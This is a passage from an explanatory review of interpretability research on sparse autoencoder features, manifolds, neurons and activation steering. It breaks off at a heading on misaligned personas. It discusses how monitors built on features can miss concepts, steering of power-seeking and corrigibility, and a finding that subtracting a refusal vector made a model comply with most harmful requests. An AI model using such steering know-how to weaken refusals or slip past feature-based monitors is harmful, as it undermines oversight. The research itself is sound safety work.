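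They then tested for capture directly. For each shape, they picked the features whose directions fitted it best, as many as its subspace had dimensions, and measured how much of the shape those features could rebuild. The result was best with about four active features and got worse on either side. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features. With many more, several redundant features fired at each point and each became less specific. (Bhalla and colleagues use "shattering" for the low end of this range too, although features shared between unrelated shapes are not what their definition describes.)

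Even when the shapes were known, the best number of active features depended on the test. Groups of features belonging to the same shape were easiest to recognise from their joint activity when about 8 to 16 features were active. The test data combined four shapes at a time, and the shapes average between two and three dimensions, so capturing all four at once would take about ten active features, which falls within that range.

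An analyst can therefore describe the same activations as a compact set of coordinates or a scattered set of detectors by changing one setting. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which shapes are present or how many dimensions they have, so there is no obvious way to choose the right value for that setting.

### Features in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues next trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and looked for manifolds that represent quantities such as temperature, age, colour and calendar year. They used prompts that varied one quantity at a time, for example by inserting different temperatures into the same sentence. None of the designs captured these manifolds compactly. The share of variance explained levelled off only after the researchers had included many more features than the subspace has dimensions. They concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

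Individual features responded to limited stretches of the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of temperature, where one feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the scale and another, for extreme heat, is active at the other. The pattern for years was more complicated, as most SAEs had some features that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

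A developer who monitors one such feature may be watching only part of a quantity. For example, the study included political slant, and a monitor on a feature at one end of that scale could miss a slant in the other direction. The developer would not learn this from the label, which correctly describes the part of the scale the feature covers. A feature that follows the last digit of the year causes false alarms instead, since an alarm intended for 1987 would also go off for 1977 and 1997.

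The word "shattering" is accurate only if the model represents the concept as a single structure. Bhalla and colleagues treat the days of the week as a manifold, but Gupta and colleagues concluded that the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, represents them as seven separate states. If Gupta and colleagues are right, an SAE with one feature per day describes the model correctly. The case for dilution is stronger for temperature or age, where intermediate values clearly exist and nobody expects the model to have a separate state for each.

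### Grouping features by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many features, an analyst needs to find out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions. This can fail for tiled manifolds, because features on distant stretches may point in different directions, and for captured manifolds, because their features may be perpendicular.

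Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active at the same time. Simple counts are misleading, because a feature that is active on most tokens coincides with everything, and two features may coincide only because each tends to accompany a third. To separate these effects, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be +1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity *s* a probability whose logarithm is a sum of simple terms:

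$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

The number *h<sub>i</sub>* accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling *J<sub>ij</sub>* measures the direct link between two features after accounting for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

The numerical weekday example shows why both positive and negative associations between features matter. Each of its seven features is active on a third of the circle, so if they were independent, any two would be active together on 11 percent of it. Instead, neighbouring days overlap on 19 percent, days two apart overlap on 5 percent, and days three apart never overlap. A method that looked only for features that fire together would link Monday to Tuesday but not to Thursday, even though strong mutual exclusion is also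 evidence that two features belong to the same circle.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record which features are active on each of a large number of tokens.
2. Fit the couplings.
3. Group features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
4. Keep a group only if its activity varies mainly along a few dimensions.

In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, couplings clearly separated the three quantities. So did a measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but similarity of direction did not. On a full dictionary of 32,768 features, the procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political slant without any of these being specified in advance. It also found an unexpected group for the degree of measurement error or imprecision in scientific text.

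Bhalla and colleagues call this approach a workaround. It works best when features are clearly captured or clearly shattered. In diluted dictionaries, the kind they found in Llama, the couplings are mixed and the groups are less distinct. The approach also misses any feature the SAE missed, because it can only group features that the dictionary contains.

### One model, many dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, and a different random seed leads to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how different in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the dictionaries twice, once comparing the directions that detect features and once comparing the directions that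 features add to the SAE's output. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared 30 percent. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

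Many of these "orphan" features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

If an auditor searches a dictionary for a dangerous concept and finds nothing, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. On average, a feature from the first Pythia SAE had a 58 percent chance of having no close counterpart in the second. Training more SAEs helps only slowly, since a third of the features were still unique after nine had been trained. If the auditor has labelled examples of the concept, training a probe is a more direct test.

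Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring picture. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature would reappear with a new seed. The average was about 75 percent. Most features were at one of two extremes, recurring in nearly every SAE or in almost none. (They used a smaller dictionary and compared only the directions that features add, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.)

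The unstable features mattered much less. Removing four times as many of them as of the stable ones still barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions. They were also more often about spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. GPT-5 could judge with 88 percent accuracy whether a feature was stable from its written explanation alone, so an auditor could use explanations as a first warning of instability.

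However, these tests measured average effects on ordinary text. The unstable features were active on about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. A behaviour that appears only rarely would hardly change the average effect, but safety teams are often interested in such behaviours.

Curved representations offer one explanation for the instability, because many different tilings can cover the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues found support for this when they compared SAEs of different designs. The features matched poorly across dictionaries, but the dictionaries arranged the points on a particular manifold in much the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features together fill a region of activation space that reappears with every seed.

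Neither result shows that most orphan features are pieces of small curves. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found takes up around 60 percent of the available dimensions, far more than any manifold discussed here. Different tilings of a simple circle would not produce orphans either. If seven evenly spaced features cover a circle, any direction in the same plane is within 26 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine of at least 0.90, well above the cut-off of 0.7. Manifolds with more dimensions leave more room for dictionaries to differ.

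A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily come closer to a model's basic units. If SAE features were those units, there should be only one correct and complete set of them, and no feature should divide into smaller ones. But features can split in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also reports that a second SAE, trained on the feature directions of a large dictionary, broke them down into parts that resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. A feature in the large dictionary can therefore be both a piece of a broader feature and a combination of several features.

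The number of features an audit finds does not show how many mechanisms a network has. One audit may find fifty features related to deception and another five because they used dictionaries of different sizes to describe the same mechanism. A developer who deletes one of the fifty may have removed a fiftieth of a mechanism, a redundant copy, or something that also serves other purposes. Counting neurons is no more reliable, because Yavuz found questions on which either of two separate sets of neurons could change the answer.

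### Blocks instead of directions

A more direct solution is to change the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, train dictionaries made of blocks, where each block is a small group of directions that spans a subspace. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zD\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_{2,0},$$

where the last term counts active blocks instead of active directions. Once a block is active, it can use all its directions at no extra cost, so there is no longer a reason to divide a curve into pieces. The values within a block can also be negative, which allows a single block to cover a full circle. The length of a block's contribution indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which value the concept has. A monitor could use the two separately.

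On artificial data similar to the 48 shapes, a single block could rebuild 93 to 97 percent of a shape's variance, compared with about 53 percent for a single SAE feature. This comparison favours blocks, because one direction can't rebuild a circle however well the SAE was trained. The researchers also generated the data according to their method's assumptions.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on real activations by asking how many bits each would need to transmit an activation with a given accuracy. Some of those bits list which units are active. Suppose a dictionary has 3,000 directions, of which 30 are active. Listing them individually takes about 239 bits. If the same directions form 1,000 blocks of three, listing ten active blocks takes about 78. Larger blocks save bits on the list but need more numbers to specify a position. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions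 gave the shortest descriptions. When the researchers allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the blocks used only about three on average.

The best check used lighting, because the researchers could control it. They rendered 3D models of twelve objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, with the sun in different positions, and found a block whose strength followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. The block responded on all twelve, which is evidence that it represents light rather than the shape of a particular object.

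They also studied a well-known group of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover most of the circle. SAE features fill many of the gaps but divide the circle into even more pieces. A single block covers all orientations. Three patterns, which complete one, two and three cycles as the line turns through a full circle, account for 89 percent of the block's variance. This helps explain why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

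Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE features for this circle an artifact of the method. They may be right about the features, but neurons also tile the circle, and those can't be an artifact of the method because they are part of the network. All these results come from vision models. The researchers doubt that blocks would suit language directly, so the method is so far only a proposal for language models.

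### The case for neurons

Researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 avoid some of these problems, because a network's neurons stay the same whatever random seed is used to train an autoencoder. But people may not be able to understand the neurons.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE features partly because they used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own values and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. Their main task was grammatical agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and applied two tests to the ones they selected. Setting all other neurons to their average should preserve the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only the selected neurons to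 their average should remove it. A set of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, similar to the number of SAE features needed.

They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Their method selected 257 neurons for this question, and they picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same six groups among dictionary features in another model, so neurons and dictionary features led to much the same account. But a person chose the 23 neurons, and intervening on the group for the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer at any strength tried.

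Cammarata makes a broader claim about neurons. A neuron in a modern MLP can take positive or negative values, and each sign, or "pole", may have its own role. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main role, another 7 percent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which used an older model and weaker tools, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

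Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, which depends on the layer, the cutoff for weak activations, and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97 percent of cases are not arbitrary mixtures.

The proposed explanation for the remaining mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones as the network trains. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily have taken it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata's case against superposition also rests on a well-known example in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs,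 but no later neuron used the combination to recover the car.

This explanation makes "one job" a flexible standard, because almost any two patterns have some connection and an analyst looking for one will often find it. Testing the claim requires predictions that could fail, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, a model had to predict the neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with these predictions recovered 73 percent of the performance that such a replacement could recover.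 The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's influence comes mostly from its strongest activations. They studied what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped the cases in which the neuron plays the same role. Most neurons had only one role, or one far more important than the others.

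*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which its automatic description doesn't mention. Looking only at its inputs would suggest that the neuron has two jobs, when its output shows that it has one.

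Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. They therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the network applies only in certain contexts.

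### How many neurons a model needs

Even if each neuron is easy to understand, there may be too many of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neurons on each token, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. Their model is a mixture of experts, which divides its MLPs into many small parts and sends each token to a few of them. They measured neurons only in these parts and did not touch a shared part that processes every token.

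inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary dense models and six mixtures of experts. The trend towards a smaller share but a greater number held in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
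|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept also depends on what is counted. With the shared part included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the model's active neurons, or 12 percent if the strongest are chosen from all neurons together. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the way mixtures of experts sort tokens before the neurons process them. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced this sorting with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

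Cammarata's claim about what individual neurons do is consistent with these numbers, but a person can't read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token, so a complete account in terms of neurons would need automatic tools or larger units. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons, as with the 200 for verb agreement. Such an explanation is often enough for an intervention, but a judgment that a whole model is safe has to cover behaviours nobody has chosen to examine.

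Another objection concerns the texts used to test explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that an explanation is valuable because it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, since a description that works on ordinary text could miss what a neuron does when someone tries to manipulate the model.

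### Whether neurons and curves compete

Neurons and manifolds mostly describe different parts of the same process. Let *w<sub>n</sub>* be the fixed vector that belongs to neuron *n*, and *a<sub>n</sub>* the neuron's current value. If those values change with a quantity θ, such as temperature, the MLP's total contribution is

$$\sum_n a_n(\theta)\,w_n,$$

and this sum traces a curve as θ changes. The neurons determine the curve, but the curve doesn't determine the neurons, because many different sets of neurons could add up to the same one. Someone who knows only the curve can tell what later layers receive but not which neurons to change. Someone who knows only a few of the neurons may not notice that their outputs form a curve at all.

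The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and the dials they produce are an example. Cammarata and Tigges are coauthors of *Structuring Sparsity*, so the same researchers evidently find both kinds of unit useful. Neither kind gives a complete description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rather than MLP neurons build the curve for character counts, so a list of neurons would leave out most of how it is built.

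Researchers still disagree about which unit of analysis to use by default. Bhalla and colleagues want to organise interpretability around geometric structures, while Cammarata argues that the network's own mechanisms are already its legible building blocks. The results on neurons don't settle this, because a neuron can have one main job and still be one of many that together cover a structure. A curve detector in InceptionV1 has one easily described job, which is to respond to curves in one range of orientations. It would count as clean by Cammarata's standard, but a monitor that watched only this neuron would miss every curve outside that range.

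## Steering experiments along lines and curves

Descriptions of a network that agree on ordinary text can disagree about what happens when someone changes the network. Anthropic gave a small example in preliminary work from May 2026. Two dictionary features were both active on the word "green" and promoted words for green, so their usual descriptions were nearly the same. Turning down one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while turning down the other left it unchanged. The second feature mattered only when the question asked for green's hex code, the number that represents the colour on web pages.

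A steering experiment can compare a line with a curve by following each between the same two activations.

### Two formulas for one change

Suppose a researcher wants to move an activation from *h*<sub>0</sub>, the average for Monday, to *h*<sub>1</sub>, the average for Friday. Linear steering mixes the two activations:

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. This is the same as adding the steering vector *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub> with strength *t*. Manifold steering mixes the two positions on the curve instead:

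$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad u_i = s^{-1}(h_i).$$

The function *s* turns a position *u* on the curve into an activation, and its inverse turns an activation back into a position. On a weekday circle, *u* is an angle. If the curve is a straight line, both formulas give the same path, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* acknowledges that linear steering works in that case.

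In the numerical weekday example, the straight path crossed a region where no feature fired, and the descriptions were not enough to predict what a real network would do there. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Days, months, letters and ages

The experiments used four sets of addition questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" There were 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. For each possible answer, the researchers took the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model responds, and averaged them over all questions with that answer. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for days and months,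 and open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, plus one entry for all other tokens. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability is on Friday and much of the rest is on Thursday and Saturday, so the average outputs for the seven days also form a loop. To measure how far apart two outputs *p* and *q* are, they used the Hellinger distance,

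$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big\|,$$

where the square root applies to each probability separately.

The first comparison involved no steering. Distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the behaviour curve (0.999 for ages), while straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly (0.36 for ages).

The figures for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues arranged both curves in the known order. Distances along any two curves with the same order and fairly even steps will correlate. If the steps between neighbouring ages varied randomly and independently by about 30 percent on each curve, the correlation would still be about 0.99. The low figures for straight-line distance do show that it is a poor guide to how many years or letters apart two answers are.

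The researchers took 50 points along each path, replaced the model's activation with each point in turn, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

They scored each path by how far its outputs γ(*t*) strayed from the behaviour curve *M<sub>y</sub>*:

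$$E(\gamma) = \int_0^1 d_{BC}\big(\gamma(t), M_y\big)\,dt, \qquad d_{BC}(p,q) = -\log\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

The distance *d<sub>BC</sub>* is zero when two distributions are identical, so a low score means the outputs resemble those the model gives without steering.

| Task | Correlation with behaviour: curve | Correlation: straight line | Straying from natural output: curve | Straying: straight line |
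|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Part of that gap may come from how much of the activation each method changed, rather than from the shape of the path. Linear steering replaced the whole activation, including everything specific to the question, whereas manifold steering changed only the 64 dimensions that contain the curve.

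The result also doesn't show that the model uses a continuous curve. The fitted curve passes through every day's average, so a path along it from Monday to Friday passes through the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Putting those averages into the model should produce those days, whatever lies between them. Straight lines joining each day's average to the next would pass through them too. Goodfire describes the weekday data as seven clusters arranged in a rough circle, which is also what we would expect if Gupta and colleagues are right that the days are seven separate states.

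### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the test. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and used optimisation to search for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and had no information about the shape of the activation curve, but the path it found bent towards that curve. They measured the match with R², where 1 means the path lies on the curve. R² was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

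This is better evidence than the first test, since the search could have found a different route. But the target outputs pass through the intermediate answers, and the averages for those answers are an obvious place to find activations that produce these outputs. The weak match for ages suggests that activations well away from the curve can produce nearly the same outputs.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, a follow-up on the same four tasks, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) found another route. They trained a model to measure the distance between two activations by how much the outputs differ, then steered along the shortest path by that measure. They needed a list of the possible answers, but no labelled averages or assumption about order. Their method reached the intended answer on all four tasks. By Wurgaft and colleagues' score, its paths were 12 times as natural as the alternatives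 for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages. The fitted curve is therefore one useful route among several. Oozeer and colleagues do not claim that a smooth manifold exists in the model, because their data are "finite and clustered", consisting of a few hundred facts in about 21 phrasings each.

### A grid of words and a video of a car

A model could have learned the order of the weekdays from its training data, so Wurgaft and colleagues also tried an invented layout. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a long list of words produced by wandering from neighbour to neighbour. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations come to mirror such a grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid without moving them sideways, while linear steering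 again caused jumps. The researchers fitted the surface using the true grid coordinates, so they could not have done this for a layout they didn't know.

The last test used a small network trained to predict the next frame of a video game in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The activations for different positions form a curve that folds back on itself, so positions far apart in the game can have nearly identical activations. Linear steering from a position low on the hill to one near the goal produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, followed by a sudden jump. Manifold steering moved the car smoothly up the hill.

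The correlations from this test are weaker evidence than the frames. Distances along the activation and behaviour curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines, but the researchers calculated the network's "behaviour" from the distance between its activation and the average activation for each position. The behaviour curve was therefore partly a copy of the activation curve. The frames are a more independent check because the network's own decoder produced them.

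### Changing a belief without changing its certainty

The weekday experiments concern which answer a model gives, while *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examines how certain the model is. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

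They then tried to move the model's expectation from 300 to 500. Going halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 shifted the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Following the curve shifted the mean and kept the width close to 100. A developer who used the straight line to change what a model expects would also make it less certain, and would not notice this by checking only the mean.

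Sarfati and colleagues used a list of linear detectors together with a curve. They trained a probe for each of several means, and the probes identified the mean with 87 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the layer. A probe for one pair of neighbouring means also worked on nearby pairs but got worse with distance, so the probes tile the curve much as SAE features do. The researchers could estimate a missing probe from those on either side, which would make no sense for unrelated categories such as cats and raccoons. Steering along a path derived from the probes also preserved the width, but only between about 300 and 500.

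Another of their experiments complicates the idea that the constant-width curve is the natural path. They switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much wider, which is a sensible response to surprising evidence, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So when the model updates its estimate of the mean from the prompt, it leaves the constant-width curve that manifold steering follows.

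### Curved steering of behavioural traits

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested curved steering on safety-relevant traits, such as power-seeking, in two small models. The method needs examples with and without the trait, but it doesn't need an ordered list of values like the days of the week. It maps each activation into a space whose coordinates include products of the original coordinates, moves in a straight line there, and maps the result back, which turns the line into a curve.

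The first four rows of the table show the increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the trait. The last four show the increase in the trait score, out of 100, that another language model gave to free-form answers.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
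| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons on choice questions. On free-form answers it did better in three, worse in four and tied in one, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong. For corrigibility, the trait a safety team would most want to increase, the better method depended on the model.

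It is also unclear whether the successes come from curvature. Raval and colleagues compared straight-line distances between activations with distances along a surface they had fitted, and took large differences as evidence that the surface bends. But the fitted distances grow where data are scarce, so gaps between clusters would produce large differences even without curvature. They found clusters in the corrigibility data, each with a different best steering direction. A separate steering vector for each cluster might therefore steer as well as a curve, and that would be a description in terms of directions.

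### Directions that reverse the intended effect

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, use the word "curvature" for something else. They ask how a model's output responds to small changes in the steering vector *v*. Let *L*(*v*) be the average loss, which is low when the steered model gives high probability to a first word that signals the intended behaviour. The matrix of second derivatives,

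$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v),$$

describes how quickly the effect of steering changes as *v* changes. Sharp directions are those in which it changes fastest. They are not simply the directions in which natural activations vary most. In a direct comparison, the two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would.

The researchers took standard steering vectors, each the difference between two average activations, and separated out the part that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each, on positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests. Steering with the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, meaning that the wrong first word was more likely than the right one on 53 to 100 percent of inputs.

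The lower end of that range is weak evidence of a reversal, because random directions scored 60 to 86 percent in most conditions. The result is clearer for refusal in Llama, where the rate was 100 percent at every layer tested. It is also clearer in longer outputs, where the sharp part reversed the behaviour in 18 of 19 conditions for sentiment and honest disagreement, although for refusal it mostly produced incoherent text.

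The sharp part makes up only 1 to 5 percent of a vector's squared length, but removing it had a large effect. The shortened vector did better than the original in all 25 tests on longer outputs. Qwen2.5-7B normally refused 78 percent of harmful requests. A standard vector for increasing refusal lowered this to between 36 and 44 percent, depending on the layer, while the same vector without its sharp part raised it to between 88 and 98 percent. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is above 0.97, so anyone comparing them by direction alone would have considered them interchangeable, even though they had opposite effects on the model's safety.

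The shortened vector also had drawbacks. It raised Qwen's false refusals from 4 to 11 percent on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux, though the standard vector raised them to 16 percent. The shortened vector was more useful to attackers, because subtracting it instead of adding it made Qwen comply fully with 66 percent of harmful requests, compared with 56 percent for the standard vector.

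### Traits with no known order

To fit their curves, Wurgaft and colleagues had to list the possible values, decide whether they form a loop, and obtain labelled examples of each. The outputs in their tasks also named the concept directly. None of this is available for flattery. There is no agreed list of its degrees, it may not be a single quantity, and no single token in an answer shows how flattering the answer is.

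Wurgaft and colleagues say the main limit of their study is that they did not test concepts such as refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, which they say may require several geometric structures at once, or "an altogether different object". All their experiments also changed an answer that the model had nearly finished computing. Feucht and colleagues found that, for months and weekdays, the circle near the end of the computation holds the result, while the addition happens elsewhere, so steering that circle does not correct a mistake in the addition.

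Work on refusal usually starts from a single direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two tests for such a direction: adding it should induce refusal, and removing it should suppress refusal. A researcher who proposed a curve would also have to say what the positions along it mean before anyone could check that moving between them has the right effect.

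A broad benchmark gives little reason to expect that geometry alone will solve the problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts. Some of the methods rotate activations or move them in several steps along a learned path. None of the steering methods expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects, and side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. The benchmark is indirect evidence about manifold steering, because it didn't include curves fitted to ordered values and its concepts came from a list of SAE features, which may favour methods that use directions.

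Deep Manifold's *Single Token Geometry 04*, a post on a newsletter that promotes a rival theory, objects to the word "manifold" itself. It argues that the fitted curves are traces of a computation, not the object that produces them, and that the method doesn't explain why the activation and behaviour curves should match. The post offers no experiment to support its own theory, but the first criticism is fair. A curve through averages from one question template describes those averages, and gives no reason to expect the same shape in a long conversation.

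Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can match almost any algorithm to a network. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to natural activations helps rule out such uninformative matches. The fitting limits where the curve can go near the data, but the analyst is still free to choose which values to average and in what order to connect them.

### Natural output as an aim

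Wurgaft and colleagues judge steering by how closely the outputs resemble the model's usual ones, not by whether they are correct. If the answer to a question is "Wednesday" and a researcher steers the model to a confident "Friday", the output can still score perfectly.

In safety work, a model's usual behaviour is often the problem. If a model habitually flatters its users, steering that stays close to its natural outputs may preserve the flattery. Azizi and colleagues deliberately moved the model away from its usual behaviour when they raised refusal above its normal rate. Unnatural output can also make errors easier to notice. Someone who asks for a day of the week and gets an unrelated word knows that something has gone wrong, but could easily miss a fluent wrong answer.

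Developers still have good reason to avoid unnatural states. Earlier tests of a model, and monitors trained on its ordinary activations, may not apply to states it never normally enters. Evaluators who steer a model to make it less aware of being tested also need the rest of its behaviour to match real use. In both cases, keeping the states natural limits side effects, but a developer has to measure the intended change separately.

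As in the numerical weekday example, the choice of path matters little for a complete replacement and much more at intermediate strengths. A developer would use intermediate strengths to make a model somewhat less flattering without making it rude.

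## Personas and emotions as separate features or as positions

Researchers have described traits such as malice, flattery and desperation both as separate features and as positions on a scale or in a space, even though these traits have no known order like that of weekdays. The two descriptions often come from different teams who studied different models, so it is hard to tell whether the descriptions are equivalent or merely concern the same behaviour.

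### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

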